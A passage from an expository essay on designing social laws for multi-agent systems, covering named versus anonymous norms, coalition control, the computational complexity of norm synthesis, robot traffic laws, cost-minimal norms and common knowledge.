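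This works if the four outsiders all take task 1. A then sends four of its members to task 1 and two to task 2, which gives the required split of eight and two. If the outsiders all take task 2, A cannot reach that split, because even sending all six of its members to task 1 leaves that task two agents short. The norm therefore has to specify which action the outsiders share.

The demand can also take the form "all do the same", which no table of allowed actions can express. The four outsiders have 2⁴ = 16 joint actions, and this form permits only two of them, all on task 1 or all on task 2. A table that permits both must list both tasks in every outsider's cell, so it permits all 16.

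Under the usual definition, a norm lists forbidden actions for each agent and state, so what an agent may do never depends on what the others do. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Playing with Norms*, regard this as a shortcoming and add two broader kinds of norm. A collective norm directly forbids combinations of actions, which their systems describe by how many agents take each action. Their individual norm still gives each agent a list of forbidden actions, but the list can vary with the other agents' actions.

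A collective norm for the ten agents could be "exactly two of you take task 2". It permits all 45 successful assignments and no others, without specifying which two agents take the task. But it does little more than restate the objective. An agent who wants to comply still has to work out whether she is one of the two, as she did before there was a norm. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak acknowledge that agents may be unable to comply with such norms unless they first decide together what each will do.

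We can put the same content into an individual norm: "take task 2 if fewer than two others take it; otherwise take task 1". Everyone complies only when exactly two agents take task 2. If three or more take it, each of them shares it with at least two others and ought to switch to task 1. If fewer than two take it, everyone on task 1 ought to switch to task 2. This norm is also anonymous, yet full compliance guarantees that both tasks get done. But agents who choose simultaneously cannot tell what it requires of them.

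If the agents choose one after another in public, they can follow the norm in the form "take task 2 if fewer than two agents have taken it so far". The state then includes the running count, so the rule is again an ordinary table of allowed actions. The rule is the same for every agent, and the order in which they choose determines who may take task 2.

Norms that depend on other agents' actions can also be satisfied in ways that the designer did not intend. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak describe a jazz trio in which each player can stay idle or play the piano, the double bass or the drums. Their norm forbids each player to play while either of the others is idle, and requires each to play their own instrument when the others are playing the remaining two. They present it as a guarantee that the concert takes place if everyone complies. However, the players also comply if all three stay idle,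 because the norm then forbids each of them to start.

### What it is worth to see the others choose first

Pedersen and colleagues then present a norm that fits in a table and has fewer requirements. It requires two of the four outsiders to work on task 1 and leaves the other two free. A's six members see what the free agents choose and then supply any agents task 2 still needs, so task 2 always ends up with two.

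The same norm fails if everyone chooses at once. Whatever number A sends to task 2, the free agents may add none, one or two, and at most one of those totals is right. If each free agent tosses a fair coin, A does best to send one member to task 2, and it then succeeds half the time. To secure both tasks without seeing the others' choices, A needs all four outsiders to have an order and follow it. The orders can differ. For example, the norm may send one or two outsiders to task 2, and A then sends that many fewer of its own members.

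How many agents can a norm leave free if A does see their choices? As percentages of the whole group, *a* is A's share, *t* is the share that the norm orders onto task 2, and *f* is the free share. The outsiders put between *t* and *t* + *f* on task 2, and A must bring the total to exactly 20.

- A cannot take anyone off task 2, so the outsiders must never exceed the target: *t* + *f* ≤ 20.
- A can add at most its own members, so it must be able to reach the target when no free agent helps: *t* + *a* ≥ 20.

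The first condition gives *f* ≤ 20 − *t*, so *f* cannot exceed 20. The second gives 20 − *t* ≤ *a*, so *f* cannot exceed *a* either. These limits are also sufficient, because if the free share exceeds neither 20 per cent nor A's share, the designer can order just enough agents onto task 2 to cover what A could not supply, and the remaining outsiders onto task 1.

A can therefore be very small, such as one agent out of ten. Suppose the norm assigns one agent to task 2 and seven to task 1, and leaves one free. The agent in A waits for the free agent to choose and then does the opposite, so task 2 always gets exactly two agents. If *a* is at least 80, at most 20 per cent of the agents are outside A, and they can all be free. No norm is needed then, because eight agents out of ten can reach both tasks by responding to what the other two choose.

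The same reasoning gives the limits for the other objectives. The free share cannot exceed the share of agents outside A.

| Objective | Largest free share if all choose at once | Largest free share if A sees the others first |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 succeeds | 10% | 20%, or A's share plus 10 if that is less |
| Task 2 succeeds | 40% | 60%, or A's share plus 40 if that is less |
| Both succeed | 0% | 20%, or A's share if that is less |

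A's size does not appear in the middle column. When everyone chooses at once, A's ability to coordinate means the designer need not give orders to its members, but it does not free any outsiders. Outsiders gain freedom only when A can adjust to them. Their relative gain is largest when the objective is strict, since the free share for both tasks together rises from zero to as much as 20 per cent.

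Observation has this effect because it enlarges A's set of strategies. In *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, Kroupa and Teheux (2014) describe a two-player game in which the second player moves after seeing the first player's choice. Each of the second player's strategies is then a reply plan, with one reply for each choice the first player might make. An agent who picks between two tasks without looking has two strategies. If she can look at one other agent first, she has four: always task 1, always task 2, copy, and do the opposite. With a single watcher, "do the opposite" succeeds whatever the free agent does. So once reply plans count as strategies, A can secure an outcome that it could otherwise reach only by responding to the other agent's choice.

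With six watchers and two free agents, there are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, reply plans, but A can ignore most of the differences between them. It only needs to know how many free agents took task 2, which can be zero, one or two.

A also needs a way to divide its own work. Suppose its six members see that task 2 is one agent short but have not agreed who should go. They face the ten agents' original problem on a smaller scale. If each volunteers with probability one sixth, exactly one volunteers only about 40 per cent of the time. A standing order, such as "the lowest-numbered member goes first", would solve this, but it is also a rule that distinguishes between members. When Pedersen and colleagues assume that A can coordinate, they assume that it already has such a rule.

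### Letting a coalition choose which task succeeds

A designer may want to let a coalition control the outcome, not just bring about one outcome. Pedersen and colleagues ask for a norm under which A, still with 60 per cent of the agents, can choose whether task 1 or task 2 succeeds, whatever the remaining free agents do. All agents choose at once, so A can't see the others' choices before making its own.

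Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's definition of a useful social law includes this kind of requirement. The designer's goals must hold under every combination of strategies that the law allows. For each of an agent's goals, the agent must have an allowed strategy that achieves it whatever the others do within the law, and she may use a different strategy for each goal. If we treat A as one agent with two goals, "task 1 succeeds" and "task 2 succeeds", A needs a plan for each.

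Pedersen and colleagues' norm requires two outsiders to work on task 1 and one to work on task 2, and leaves the fourth free. If A sends all six members to task 1, eight or nine agents work on it, depending on what the free outsider does, and the task succeeds. If A instead sends half its members to task 2, four or five agents work on it, and that task succeeds. The paper describes this second plan as "50% of the members in A", which has to mean half of A, or 30 per cent of the whole group. Sending 50 per cent of the whole group would put six or seven agents on task 2, and seven is too many.

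The paper says that no anonymous norm can achieve this if only 30 per cent of the agents comply, but the counts contradict that. If an anonymous norm forbids task 2 to everyone and only the same three outsiders obey it, all three are on task 1, while the fourth outsider and A do as they like.

| Norm that the three outsiders obey | A's aim | A's members on task 1 and task 2 | Total on task 1 | Total on task 2 |
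|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named orders | task 1 succeeds | 6 and 0 | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Named orders | task 2 succeeds | 3 and 3 | 5 or 6 | 4 or 5 |
| Ban on task 2 | task 1 succeeds | 5 and 1 | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Ban on task 2 | task 2 succeeds | 3 and 3 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 |

Under the ban, A can secure task 1 by sending five members there (50% of the whole group), or task 2 by sending three (30%). The named norm assigns one agent outside A to task 2 so that the ten agents cannot all end up on task 1. The ban assigns no outsider to task 2, but a member of A can go there instead.

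The anonymous norm works here only because A's members ignore it. The ban applies to them too, and if they obeyed it, A would have no choice left to make. The named norm places no restriction on A's members, so A has the same control whether everyone complies or only the three outsiders do. The ban still depends on a distinction between agents, but the distinction is in who complies rather than in the norm's text. A designer who relies on the ban needs the three outsiders to obey it and A's six members to ignore it.

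### When the norm has to name agents

Names are also necessary when the coordinating coalition, A, is small. If A has at least 20 per cent of the agents, it can fill task 2 by itself, and the designer only has to keep enough outsiders away from that task, which a single ban on all outsiders does. If A has less than 20 per cent, some outsiders must go to task 2 while most stay on task 1, and a single rule for all outsiders cannot require both.

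In the extreme case, A is again one agent out of ten, and everyone chooses at once. The norm orders one outsider onto task 2 and seven onto task 1, and leaves the ninth free. If A's only member takes task 1, there are one or two agents on task 2, so task 1 succeeds. If she takes task 2, there are two or three, so task 2 succeeds. She can thus decide which task is certain to succeed, because the norm has fixed enough of the other agents' choices. No anonymous norm can give her this power. Under a ban on task 2, she might be the only agent there, one too few. Under a ban on task 1, each of the nine outsiders is either bound to take task 2 or free to take it, so she cannot limit the number there to two.

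Giving the agents names is not enough, however. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two copies of one language model that had to collect eight balls without communicating. A ball counted as collected only if exactly one agent selected it. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, the pair never finished the task, even when the prompts called one agent Leader and the other Follower. Their reasoning kept leading them to the same ball, because the labels distinguished the agents but did not assign balls to them. In further tests, with some randomness and in three different settings, agents that had the labels and reasoned about the scene succeeded in 41 per cent of episodes. When the prompt also had each agent work out a division of the targets and take the part that went with its label, they succeeded in 99 per cent. A label is therefore only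 a column heading in the norm's table, and the cells below it still need to be filled in.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that agents choosing independently by the same rule can be certain to pick the same target, since the rule can specify it, but never certain to pick different ones. With two agents and eight targets, the chance that they pick different targets in a single step is at most seven in eight, whatever rule they share. The ten agents' 30 per cent chance of a correct split is the same kind of limit.

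Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar pattern in games that copies of a model played once, without communicating. Several of the smaller models did well when the two players had to make the same choice, but came close to the worst possible result when the players had to make different choices.

If names are unwelcome, perhaps because a fixed assignment seems unfair, something else has to separate the agents. Order of arrival did so above, and chance can too if the agents can see the result and try again. *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem* (Alpern and Reyniers, 2002) studies agents who want to spread out one to a place, with as many places as agents. They cannot talk, they all follow the same rule, and after every round they see how many agents are at each place. Under one rule, anyone who is alone stays put, and the rest choose at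 random among the places that do not have exactly one occupant. With three agents, this takes 1.6 rounds on average after a random start, compared with 3.5 if all three choose afresh every round. With ten agents, choosing afresh takes about 2,755 rounds on average.

A similar rule works for the two tasks, provided that the agents can see the head count and revise their choices before work begins. In the first round, each agent takes task 2 with probability 0.2. If *k* agents are then on task 2 and *k* is more than two, each of them stays with probability 2/*k*. If *k* is less than two, each agent on task 1 moves to task 2 with probability (2 − *k*)/(10 − *k*). All other agents stay where they are, and nobody moves once the count is two. Every round has at least a 30 per cent chance of producing the right split, so the agents need at most a little over three rounds on average, and the chance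 that ten rounds are not enough is below 3 per cent. The rule is the same for all ten agents, but it is more demanding than a table of allowed actions because it prescribes probabilities.

An outside coordinator can remove even that delay. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a mediator from game theory who draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it. For the ten agents, the mediator would draw one of the 45 successful assignments and give each agent a slip naming its task. The norm "take the task on your slip" is anonymous, because the slips distinguish the agents without using their names. It succeeds at the first attempt and sends each agent to task 2 one time in five.

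Lee and colleagues are concerned with teams of artificial agents, such as warehouse robots, whose assignments go out of date as conditions change. They want a coordinator to watch the whole team as it works and issue new roles from time to time. By contrast, a norm that names agents 3 and 7 fixes their roles permanently. If agent 3 cannot get to task 2 and stays on task 1, the split becomes nine to one and task 2 fails, because the norm forbids everyone else to take agent 3's place. A coalition that sees the others' choices before it acts could send one of its own members instead.

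## When a sufficient norm exists and how hard it is to find

Suppose task 1 needed at least 90 per cent of the agents and task 2 still needed at least 20 per cent. No split of the agents would satisfy both, and no norm could help, because a norm only removes options. A sufficient norm can therefore exist only if the whole group can already bring about the objective. For many objectives, this condition is also enough to guarantee that such a norm exists.

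### From a joint strategy to a norm

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge proved this in *Social Laws in Alternating Time* (2007) for objectives that are plain facts about states. A plain fact, such as "the trains have not crashed", does not mention what agents can do or what will happen later. If φ is a plain fact, an effective norm for φ exists exactly when

S, q₀ ⊨ ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩□φ,

where Ag is the grand coalition. The formula means that all the agents together have a joint strategy that keeps φ true forever.

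One half of the proof turns the joint strategy into a norm. In ATL, a strategy for keeping a fact true can depend on the current state alone, so it gives each agent one action in each state. The norm forbids all other actions. If all agents comply, they carry out the strategy, and φ stays true. The other half starts from an effective norm. Every agent has at least one allowed action in every state, so each can choose one for each state and always take it there. These choices form a joint strategy, and φ holds in every state the agents reach because the norm is effective. Both halves work because removing actions does not change which plain facts hold in a state.

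To test the condition, a designer starts with all the states in which φ holds. She crosses out any state from which every joint action leads outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the initial state remains, a norm exists, and she can write one by choosing, in each remaining state, a joint action that stays inside the set. In the tunnel, all eight states without a crash remain after the first pass, because the trains can avoid a crash from each of them. If waiting trains had no brakes and had to enter, she would cross out q₅, since both trains would enter together. The norm would then have to hold one train back earlier, in q₀.

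The theorem guarantees only that some norm works if everyone complies. The norm from the proof is a dictatorship, and agents who cannot tell the states apart may be unable to follow it.

### Objectives about what agents can do

The equivalence fails when the objective mentions abilities, because a norm changes what agents are able to do. In a two-state counterexample, an agent is inside a room and can stay or leave, but once outside she cannot return. Let φ be "she is inside, and she can secure that she will be outside at the next step". Without a norm, she can keep φ true forever by staying, since she can still leave at any step. Yet no norm is effective for φ. If it allows her to leave, she may do so, and φ becomes false. If it forbids her to leave, she no longer has the ability that φ requires.

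The equivalence can also fail in the other direction, because a norm may create an ability that the objective requires, as the priority norm did for the waiting westbound train. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) describes two cars at a crossing, one travelling north-south and the other east-west. At each step, each car can go or do nothing, and they crash if both go. A traffic light that forbids one car to go at odd steps and the other at even steps lets each guarantee itself a safe crossing by going on its own turns.

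A norm that restricts only the agents outside a coalition can never reduce what the coalition can secure, because its members keep all their strategies and the outsiders have fewer ways to stop them. If a norm restricts only the members, the coalition can never secure more than it could before. The traffic light restricts both cars, so each can go only half the time but is certain that the other will be stopped when it does.

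### Checking a norm and finding one

Designers face three computational problems: checking whether a given norm achieves the objective (effectiveness), deciding whether any norm does (feasibility), and finding one that does (synthesis).

| Question | Objective is a plain fact | Objective is any ATL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | polynomial | polynomial |
| Feasibility | polynomial | NP-complete |
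| Synthesis | polynomial | at least as hard as feasibility |

"Polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system and the formula. Checking a norm is fast because a program only has to delete the forbidden transitions and test whether the formula holds in what remains, and both steps are fast. Finding a norm for a plain fact is fast because each pass of the elimination procedure either removes a state or ends the search.

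For other objectives, a program may have to search among a great many norms. The tunnel has eight states before a crash, and in each state, each train can move or idle. The norm's table therefore has 16 cells, one for each train in each state, and each cell can allow moving, idling or both. That makes 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible norms. A computer could try them all, but each additional state of this kind would multiply the number by nine.

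A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check and if a fast general method of finding solutions would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The Hamiltonian-cycle problem is a well-known example. Given a map of towns and one-way streets, it asks for a round trip that visits each town exactly once. We can turn the map into a system with one agent, where the towns are the states and the streets are the agent's actions. The objective is that, at every point in her trip, she will later visit every town, whichever allowed streets she takes.

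If the map has a round trip of the required kind, a norm that allows only its streets achieves this objective. Conversely, suppose that some norm achieves it and that the agent always leaves each town by the same allowed street. Since there are finitely many towns, she eventually repeats a single loop that passes through no town twice. The objective requires every town to still lie ahead of her, so the loop contains them all and is the required round trip. A fast method for finding norms would therefore also give a fast method for solving the Hamiltonian-cycle problem.

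Shoham and Tennenholtz had proved earlier, by a different route, that finding a useful social law is NP-complete. They start from a logical puzzle that asks for truth values satisfying every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "x or y or not z". They then give a robot one action for each of x, not-x, y, not-y and so on, and require it to pass through one state for each clause. The action for x takes the robot past a clause containing x only if the law forbids the action for not-x. For every clause, the law must therefore allow the action for at least one of its terms and forbid the opposite action, which amounts to solving the puzzle. A prohibition that helps at one clause may remove an action needed at another.

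They also show that the search becomes polynomial if only a few possible transitions start from each state, there are only a few focal states (the states between which every robot must be able to travel), the robots' plans are short, and each plan always passes through the same states. If the designer drops any one of the last three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. The search is also polynomial if a robot's state divides into a small number of parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. For example, a robot's location may depend on traffic laws but not on a law about shutting windows.

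Shoham and Tennenholtz add that the search may be worth the effort because a designer needs to do it only once, unless the system changes, while robots have to plan all the time. They also argue that finding a law need not be harder than planning, because the designer doesn't have to simulate every robot's plans. For example, a designer can see that keeping to the right prevents head-on collisions even without knowing where any robot is going.

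### Rules that depend on abilities or on the past

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's laws, the condition for taking an action is a simple statement about the state. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) allows any ATL formula as the condition. A law for the tunnel could then permit the eastbound train to enter only if the westbound train can ensure that it will be away at the next step.

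Galimullin and Kuijer prove that synthesis remains NP-complete with such conditions, even when the designer asks for several laws at once, such as one under which a coalition can reach a goal and another under which it cannot. Although a formula can be arbitrarily long, one of polynomial size is enough to distinguish any two states in a finite system that the language can distinguish at all. So whenever a suitable law exists, a reasonably short one does too. They leave open the problem of finding one law that works in every system, which they expect to require much more computation.

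These conditions still depend only on the present state, which is sometimes not enough. Suppose a robot has to keep cleaning two rooms, A and B, which open off the same corridor. It can do so by alternating, but no norm based only on its position can guarantee that it will. If the norm allows the robot to enter only one of the rooms from the corridor, the robot never cleans the other. If it allows both, the robot may choose A every time. The norm has to record which room the robot cleaned last.

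Alechina and colleagues study norms with a memory of this kind, which they call dynamic norms. The traffic light is a dynamic norm because its own state changes at every step. Adding the memory to the state turns such a norm into an ordinary table, as with the trains' timetable, but the designer would have to know in advance what to record. Synthesis finds both the memory and the prohibitions, but in the richer logic that Alechina and colleagues use for objectives, it takes at least exponential time in the worst case. Each additional alternation in the objective between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" adds another exponential.

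### Robot traffic laws

People can sometimes write a good law for a particular setting without a general method for synthesizing laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz do this for fewer than *n* robots on an *n* by *n* grid. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. Each robot receives destinations at random times. The law must prevent collisions and let every robot reach its destinations.

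Their first law sends all the robots along a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that passes through every square once and returns to its start. Robots that start on different squares and always move at the same speed never meet, so they need no sensors. But a robot may have to travel around almost the whole grid, about *n*² steps, to reach the square next to it.

Another option is to number the robots and let them move one at a time. This takes time proportional to the number of robots times the length of the journey. Robots can also block each other, and the designer must revise the schedule whenever a robot joins or leaves.

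The second law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, with neighbouring lanes running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. The same law can apply to every robot because the direction of travel distinguishes them, whereas the two trains needed a rule that named one of them. Robots must be able to detect others one square away, and a detailed rule governs their movements inside each block.

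If there are few robots compared with the length of the grid's side, a journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* under this law. A robot spends most of the extra time waiting inside the destination block, where it can switch itself off, so it uses almost no extra energy on long journeys. The third law removes the wait, and a journey then takes about *ct*, where an ordinary move takes one unit of time and the first move after a stop takes *c*. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that accelerate quickly may be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

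With more robots, the second law performs less well, and the paper proposes a fifth law. All the robots cross the grid from the bottom right to the top left, then return along the top row and down the right-hand column. On the way across, each may take almost any shortest route. Every step brings it exactly one square closer to the far corner, so robots that set out at different times can never land on the same square at once. A full circuit takes about 4*n* steps, and a robot can pass through any destination on the way.

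The last column of the table gives the time for a destination 1,000 steps away on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, leaving out smaller terms.

| Law | Sensors needed | General bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one winding route | none | about *n*² | up to 1,000,000 |
| 2: one-way lanes, with a wait | neighbouring squares | about *t* + 2*n* | 3,000 |
| 3: one-way lanes, no wait | neighbouring squares | about *ct* | 1,500 if *c* = 1.5 |
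| 5: cross and return | none | 4*n* | 4,000 |

The fifth law needs no more sensors than the first and is 250 times as fast in this example, so a poor law can waste most of what a group could achieve. The fifth law's drawback is that a robot with several errands has to go round again if it cannot fit them all into one crossing.

### Checking norms for many interchangeable agents

Checking a norm is fast relative to the size of the system, but the system may be enormous. When the agents are interchangeable, it helps to count how many take each action instead of tracking each agent separately. This shortcut seems to fail when a norm treats agents differently, because a program must then work out which counts are possible under the norm, and trying every allowed combination of actions would take too long.

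Pedersen and colleagues solve this problem with Hall's marriage theorem, a 1935 result about pairing the members of two groups. A head count gives each action a number of places, and each agent needs a place that the norm allows her to take. By Hall's theorem, every agent can get such a place exactly when, for every set of actions, there are at least as many agents allowed to take one or more of those actions as there are places in the set.

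Suppose a norm requires six of ten agents to take task 1 and two to take task 2, and lets the other two take either. Eight agents may then take task 1, and four may take task 2. A split of eight and two passes the test, because task 1 has eight places and eight agents who may fill them. A split of nine and one fails, because no agent is available for the ninth place. The program compares places with available agents in this way for each set of actions, and never has to list the assignments.

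The check takes polynomial time in the number of agents if the number of actions is fixed. With three tasks and 100 agents, it covers 5,151 head counts and compares seven non-empty sets of tasks for each. Both numbers grow quickly with the number of actions, so the check is no longer efficient when there are many actions.

The same idea can shorten the search for a norm. Each of the ten agents can have one of three entries in the table: task 1, task 2 or both. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 norms. But if everyone complies and the objective doesn't depend on which agent does what, only the number of agents with each entry matters, so the designer has to check just 66 cases.

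### Minimal and simple norms

When several norms are effective, a designer needs another reason to choose one. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prefer minimal laws, which have no unnecessary prohibitions. A designer could try to reach a minimal law by starting with any useful law and lifting its prohibitions one at a time, but deciding whether even one can be lifted is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Giving one agent a new option may force another to plan for situations that could not arise before, so the designer has to check whether the second agent still has a plan that always succeeds.

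The task is easier if the designer only has to protect one fixed plan for each of two agents. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's algorithm goes through the plans step by step and forbids an action only if it would prevent the other agent from following its plan. It finds a minimal law in polynomial time.

Laws also differ in simplicity, which depends on how many distinctions an agent has to make. Two states belong to the same class if the law allows the agent the same actions in both, and merging classes makes a law simpler. A rule that permits overtaking only when no car is coming requires drivers to see oncoming cars. At night, with poor headlamps, a complete ban on overtaking may be better, even though it forbids more.

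Simplicity and minimality can conflict. For robots on a ring of stations, the rule "always move clockwise" has a single class and is as simple as possible, but it is not minimal. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a minimal law for robots that can see two stations in each direction. Under this law, a robot may always move clockwise, may stay where it is unless another robot is immediately behind it, and may move backwards only if both stations behind it are free. The law has three classes, so it is not simple.

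No law for the ring is both minimal and simple, because a designer can simplify any law with several classes to "always move clockwise" and can relax any useful law with one class by letting a robot rest when nobody is close behind. But on the grid, a variant of the fifth traffic law is both. Finding a law with only one class is also NP-hard in general, even if both agents must have the same law.

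### The cheapest norm

Counting prohibitions treats them all alike, but some may cost more than others. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, weigh a norm's benefits against its costs. The designer attaches a value to each of several ATL formulas, and v(S†β) is the total value of those that hold under norm β. If cᵢ is agent *i*'s cost for each forbidden action and nᵢ is the number of actions that the norm forbids her, counted over all states, the profit is

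v(S†β) − Σᵢ cᵢnᵢ.

The tunnel example shows how much the costs of prohibitions can matter. Each norm below uses three prohibitions to prevent a crash. The last two columns give each norm's total cost, first if every prohibition costs 1, and then if each prohibition on the eastbound train costs 100 instead.

| Eastbound train | Westbound train | Equal costs | Eastbound costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
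| must idle in q₅ and q₆ | must idle in q₇ | 3 | 201 |
| must idle in q₆ | must idle in q₅ and q₇ | 3 | 102 |
| no restriction | must idle in q₅ and q₇, must move in q₆ | 3 | 3 |

The third norm never restricts the eastbound train, because it makes the westbound train leave the tunnel whenever the other is waiting. It has by far the lowest cost of the three if delays to the eastbound train are expensive, but all its restrictions fall on the westbound train. Alechina and colleagues note that a designer who wants to avoid this can measure cost differently. If she minimises the largest number of prohibitions on any one train, she will prefer the first two norms, which have a maximum of two, to the third.

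Choosing the most profitable norm is harder than finding any norm that works, because the program also has to rule out better ones. Wu and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for FPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems. They translate the problem into integer linear programming, a standard form for optimisation problems with whole-number variables, and use existing software to solve it. In their setting, only each agent knows its own costs, so the designer also has to pay the agents in a way that makes honest reports worthwhile.

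The cost of a dynamic norm can vary from step to step. In a version of the crossing example by Alechina and colleagues, the first car is an ambulance, so stopping it costs 100, while stopping the second car costs 1. A light that alternates between stopping each car has a maximum cost of 100 per step and an average cost of 50.5. Synthesizing a dynamic norm with a limit on the maximum cost is no harder than synthesizing one without a limit.

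Minimising the average cost is harder because there may be no norm with the lowest average. Suppose that the second car must always get another turn eventually. If the ambulance gets nine turns out of ten, the average cost falls to 10.9, and with 99 out of 100 it falls to 1.99. Longer cycles bring the average arbitrarily close to 1, but no repeating cycle reaches it. A norm could reach 1 only by making the second car's waits longer and longer, which requires unlimited memory. Alechina and colleagues show that, for some types of objective, a designer can still find a norm that comes within any chosen margin of the best possible average.

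### The norm closest to present practice

A designer may also want to change existing practice as little as possible. *Conservative Social Laws* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2012) argues that people are more likely to accept a law that changes little, and that such a law may cost less to introduce. The argument rests on how human societies seem to work, without experimental evidence, and does not settle how to measure change.

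The obvious measure of how conservative a norm is counts the transitions it deletes. In Ågotnes and colleagues' example, an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to one of three teachers. The director can keep it or return it, and the teachers can also pass it among themselves. The objective is that whenever the director has the laptop, only one thing can happen to it next. A norm can achieve this by requiring the director to return the laptop, requiring the director to keep it, or forbidding the administrator to lend it to the director. Each of these norms deletes one transition, so they are equally conservative by this measure.

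These norms have different consequences, however. If the director must keep the laptop, it may never come back, but if the director must return it, everyone can still borrow it. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore let the designer rank the features of the present system that she wants to preserve, and measure a norm by the most important feature it destroys. In their example, the most important feature is that the laptop can always return to the administrator, followed by its ability to reach the teachers and then the director. Making the director return it destroys none of these features, never lending it to the director destroys the least important, and making the director keep it destroys the most important.

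Counting transitions can also exaggerate a change. If the administrator may no longer hand the laptop to the first teacher, a transition disappears, but that teacher can still get it from a colleague. A designer who cares only whether some teacher can have the laptop would see no change. Finding the closest norm remains NP-hard under any of these measures, since it includes deciding whether any effective norm exists.

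## Whether the norm must be common knowledge

The definition of an effective norm does not specify what the agents must know about it. That depends on how they decide what to do. Suppose the designer gives each of the ten agents an instruction, and each agent will follow hers whatever happens. Agent 3 then needs to know only that she must take task 2, not that agent 7 has the same instruction or what either instruction is for. An agent who complies only when she expects compliance to do some good needs to know more.

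### What an agent needs to know

Suppose the two drivers, Alice and Bob, have both read a notice to keep left, and both want only to avoid a crash. If Alice believes that Bob has not seen the notice and will keep right, she keeps right as well. Now suppose she knows he has seen it, but believes he thinks she has not and so expects her to keep right. She then expects him to keep right to match her, so she again keeps right. Both drivers know the norm and are willing to follow it, yet Alice breaks it because of what she believes about Bob's beliefs.

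An agent may therefore need to know what the norm says, whether the others will comply, and whether the others know these things too.

| Does the agent need to know | If she follows her instruction regardless | If she complies only when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| what the norm requires of her? | yes | yes |
| that the others will comply? | no | yes, or at least that it is likely enough |
| that the others know all this too? | no | only if she has no other way to predict them |

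If Alice has watched cars keep left every day for years, she can predict what Bob will do without asking what he knows or what he thinks she knows. Her beliefs about his beliefs matter only because they help her predict his actions. Binmore (2008) likewise argues in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* that two players can carry out a Nash equilibrium if each knows what the other plans to do. In the prisoner's dilemma they do not need to know even that, because confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. An agent who sees the others act before she chooses does not need to predict their actions either.

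Some objectives are about what the agents know. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), two agents must agree on a value, 0 or 1, where agreeing means that the value is common knowledge between them. One agent chooses the value, and her choice can be common knowledge only if her strategy is too. Most norms, such as those for the trains or the two tasks, have objectives that are only about what happens.

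### Lewis's requirement

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses Eφ for "everyone knows φ" and Eᵏφ for φ preceded by *k* repetitions of "everyone knows that". Common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, means that Eᵏφ holds for every *k*.

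Lewis's definition of a convention requires common knowledge of the conformity, expectations and preferences it describes. Later in *Convention* he allows imperfect conformity, but the group must still have common knowledge that a certain fraction conforms.

Lederman (2017) argues in *Common Knowledge* that people hold infinitely many beliefs without effort, so an endless chain of knowledge need not be too much for a finite mind. For every number *n* above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times. These beliefs plausibly all come from his single belief that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus. One event can support the chain of common knowledge in a similar way. Suppose Alice and Bob stand side by side while an official reads out the norm. The event implies that the norm is in force and that both of them know the event has happened. Each can then work out that the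 other knows the norm, that the other knows that they know it, and so on for as many steps as they like.

Lewis called such an event a basis for common knowledge. He derived from it only reasons to believe each step of the chain, which is less than knowledge, and *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) cites evidence that he later thought the name a misnomer. What people conclude from a basis also depends on how they reason from evidence, so two people may hear the same announcement and disagree about whether it shows that everyone will comply. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) finds Lewis's assumptions about this reasoning rather opaque.

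An example by the philosopher Daniel Greco, which Lederman discusses, shows why the chain might matter. A professor asks her students to write down the name of a US state without talking to each other. Each gets $10 if they all name the same state, other than the one they are in. She first tells the class that she grew up in Maine, so the students will probably all write "Maine". Suppose instead that she whispers this to each student separately and adds that she is telling nobody else. Every student then knows where she grew up, but none has any reason to expect the others to write "Maine".

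She could add a level by whispering to each student that she has told everyone, but that nobody else knows she has. Many philosophers think no finite number of levels would be as good as the public announcement. Lederman is less sure, because people lose track of such statements after a few levels, and the whispers may seem useless only because they are confusing. Two formal examples avoid this difficulty because their agents never lose track.

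### Coordinated attack

Suppose the two generals on their hills now have a messenger, who has to cross the enemy's lines and may not get through. They start with no plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too, because a general who attacks alone suffers a disastrous defeat. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalized this problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

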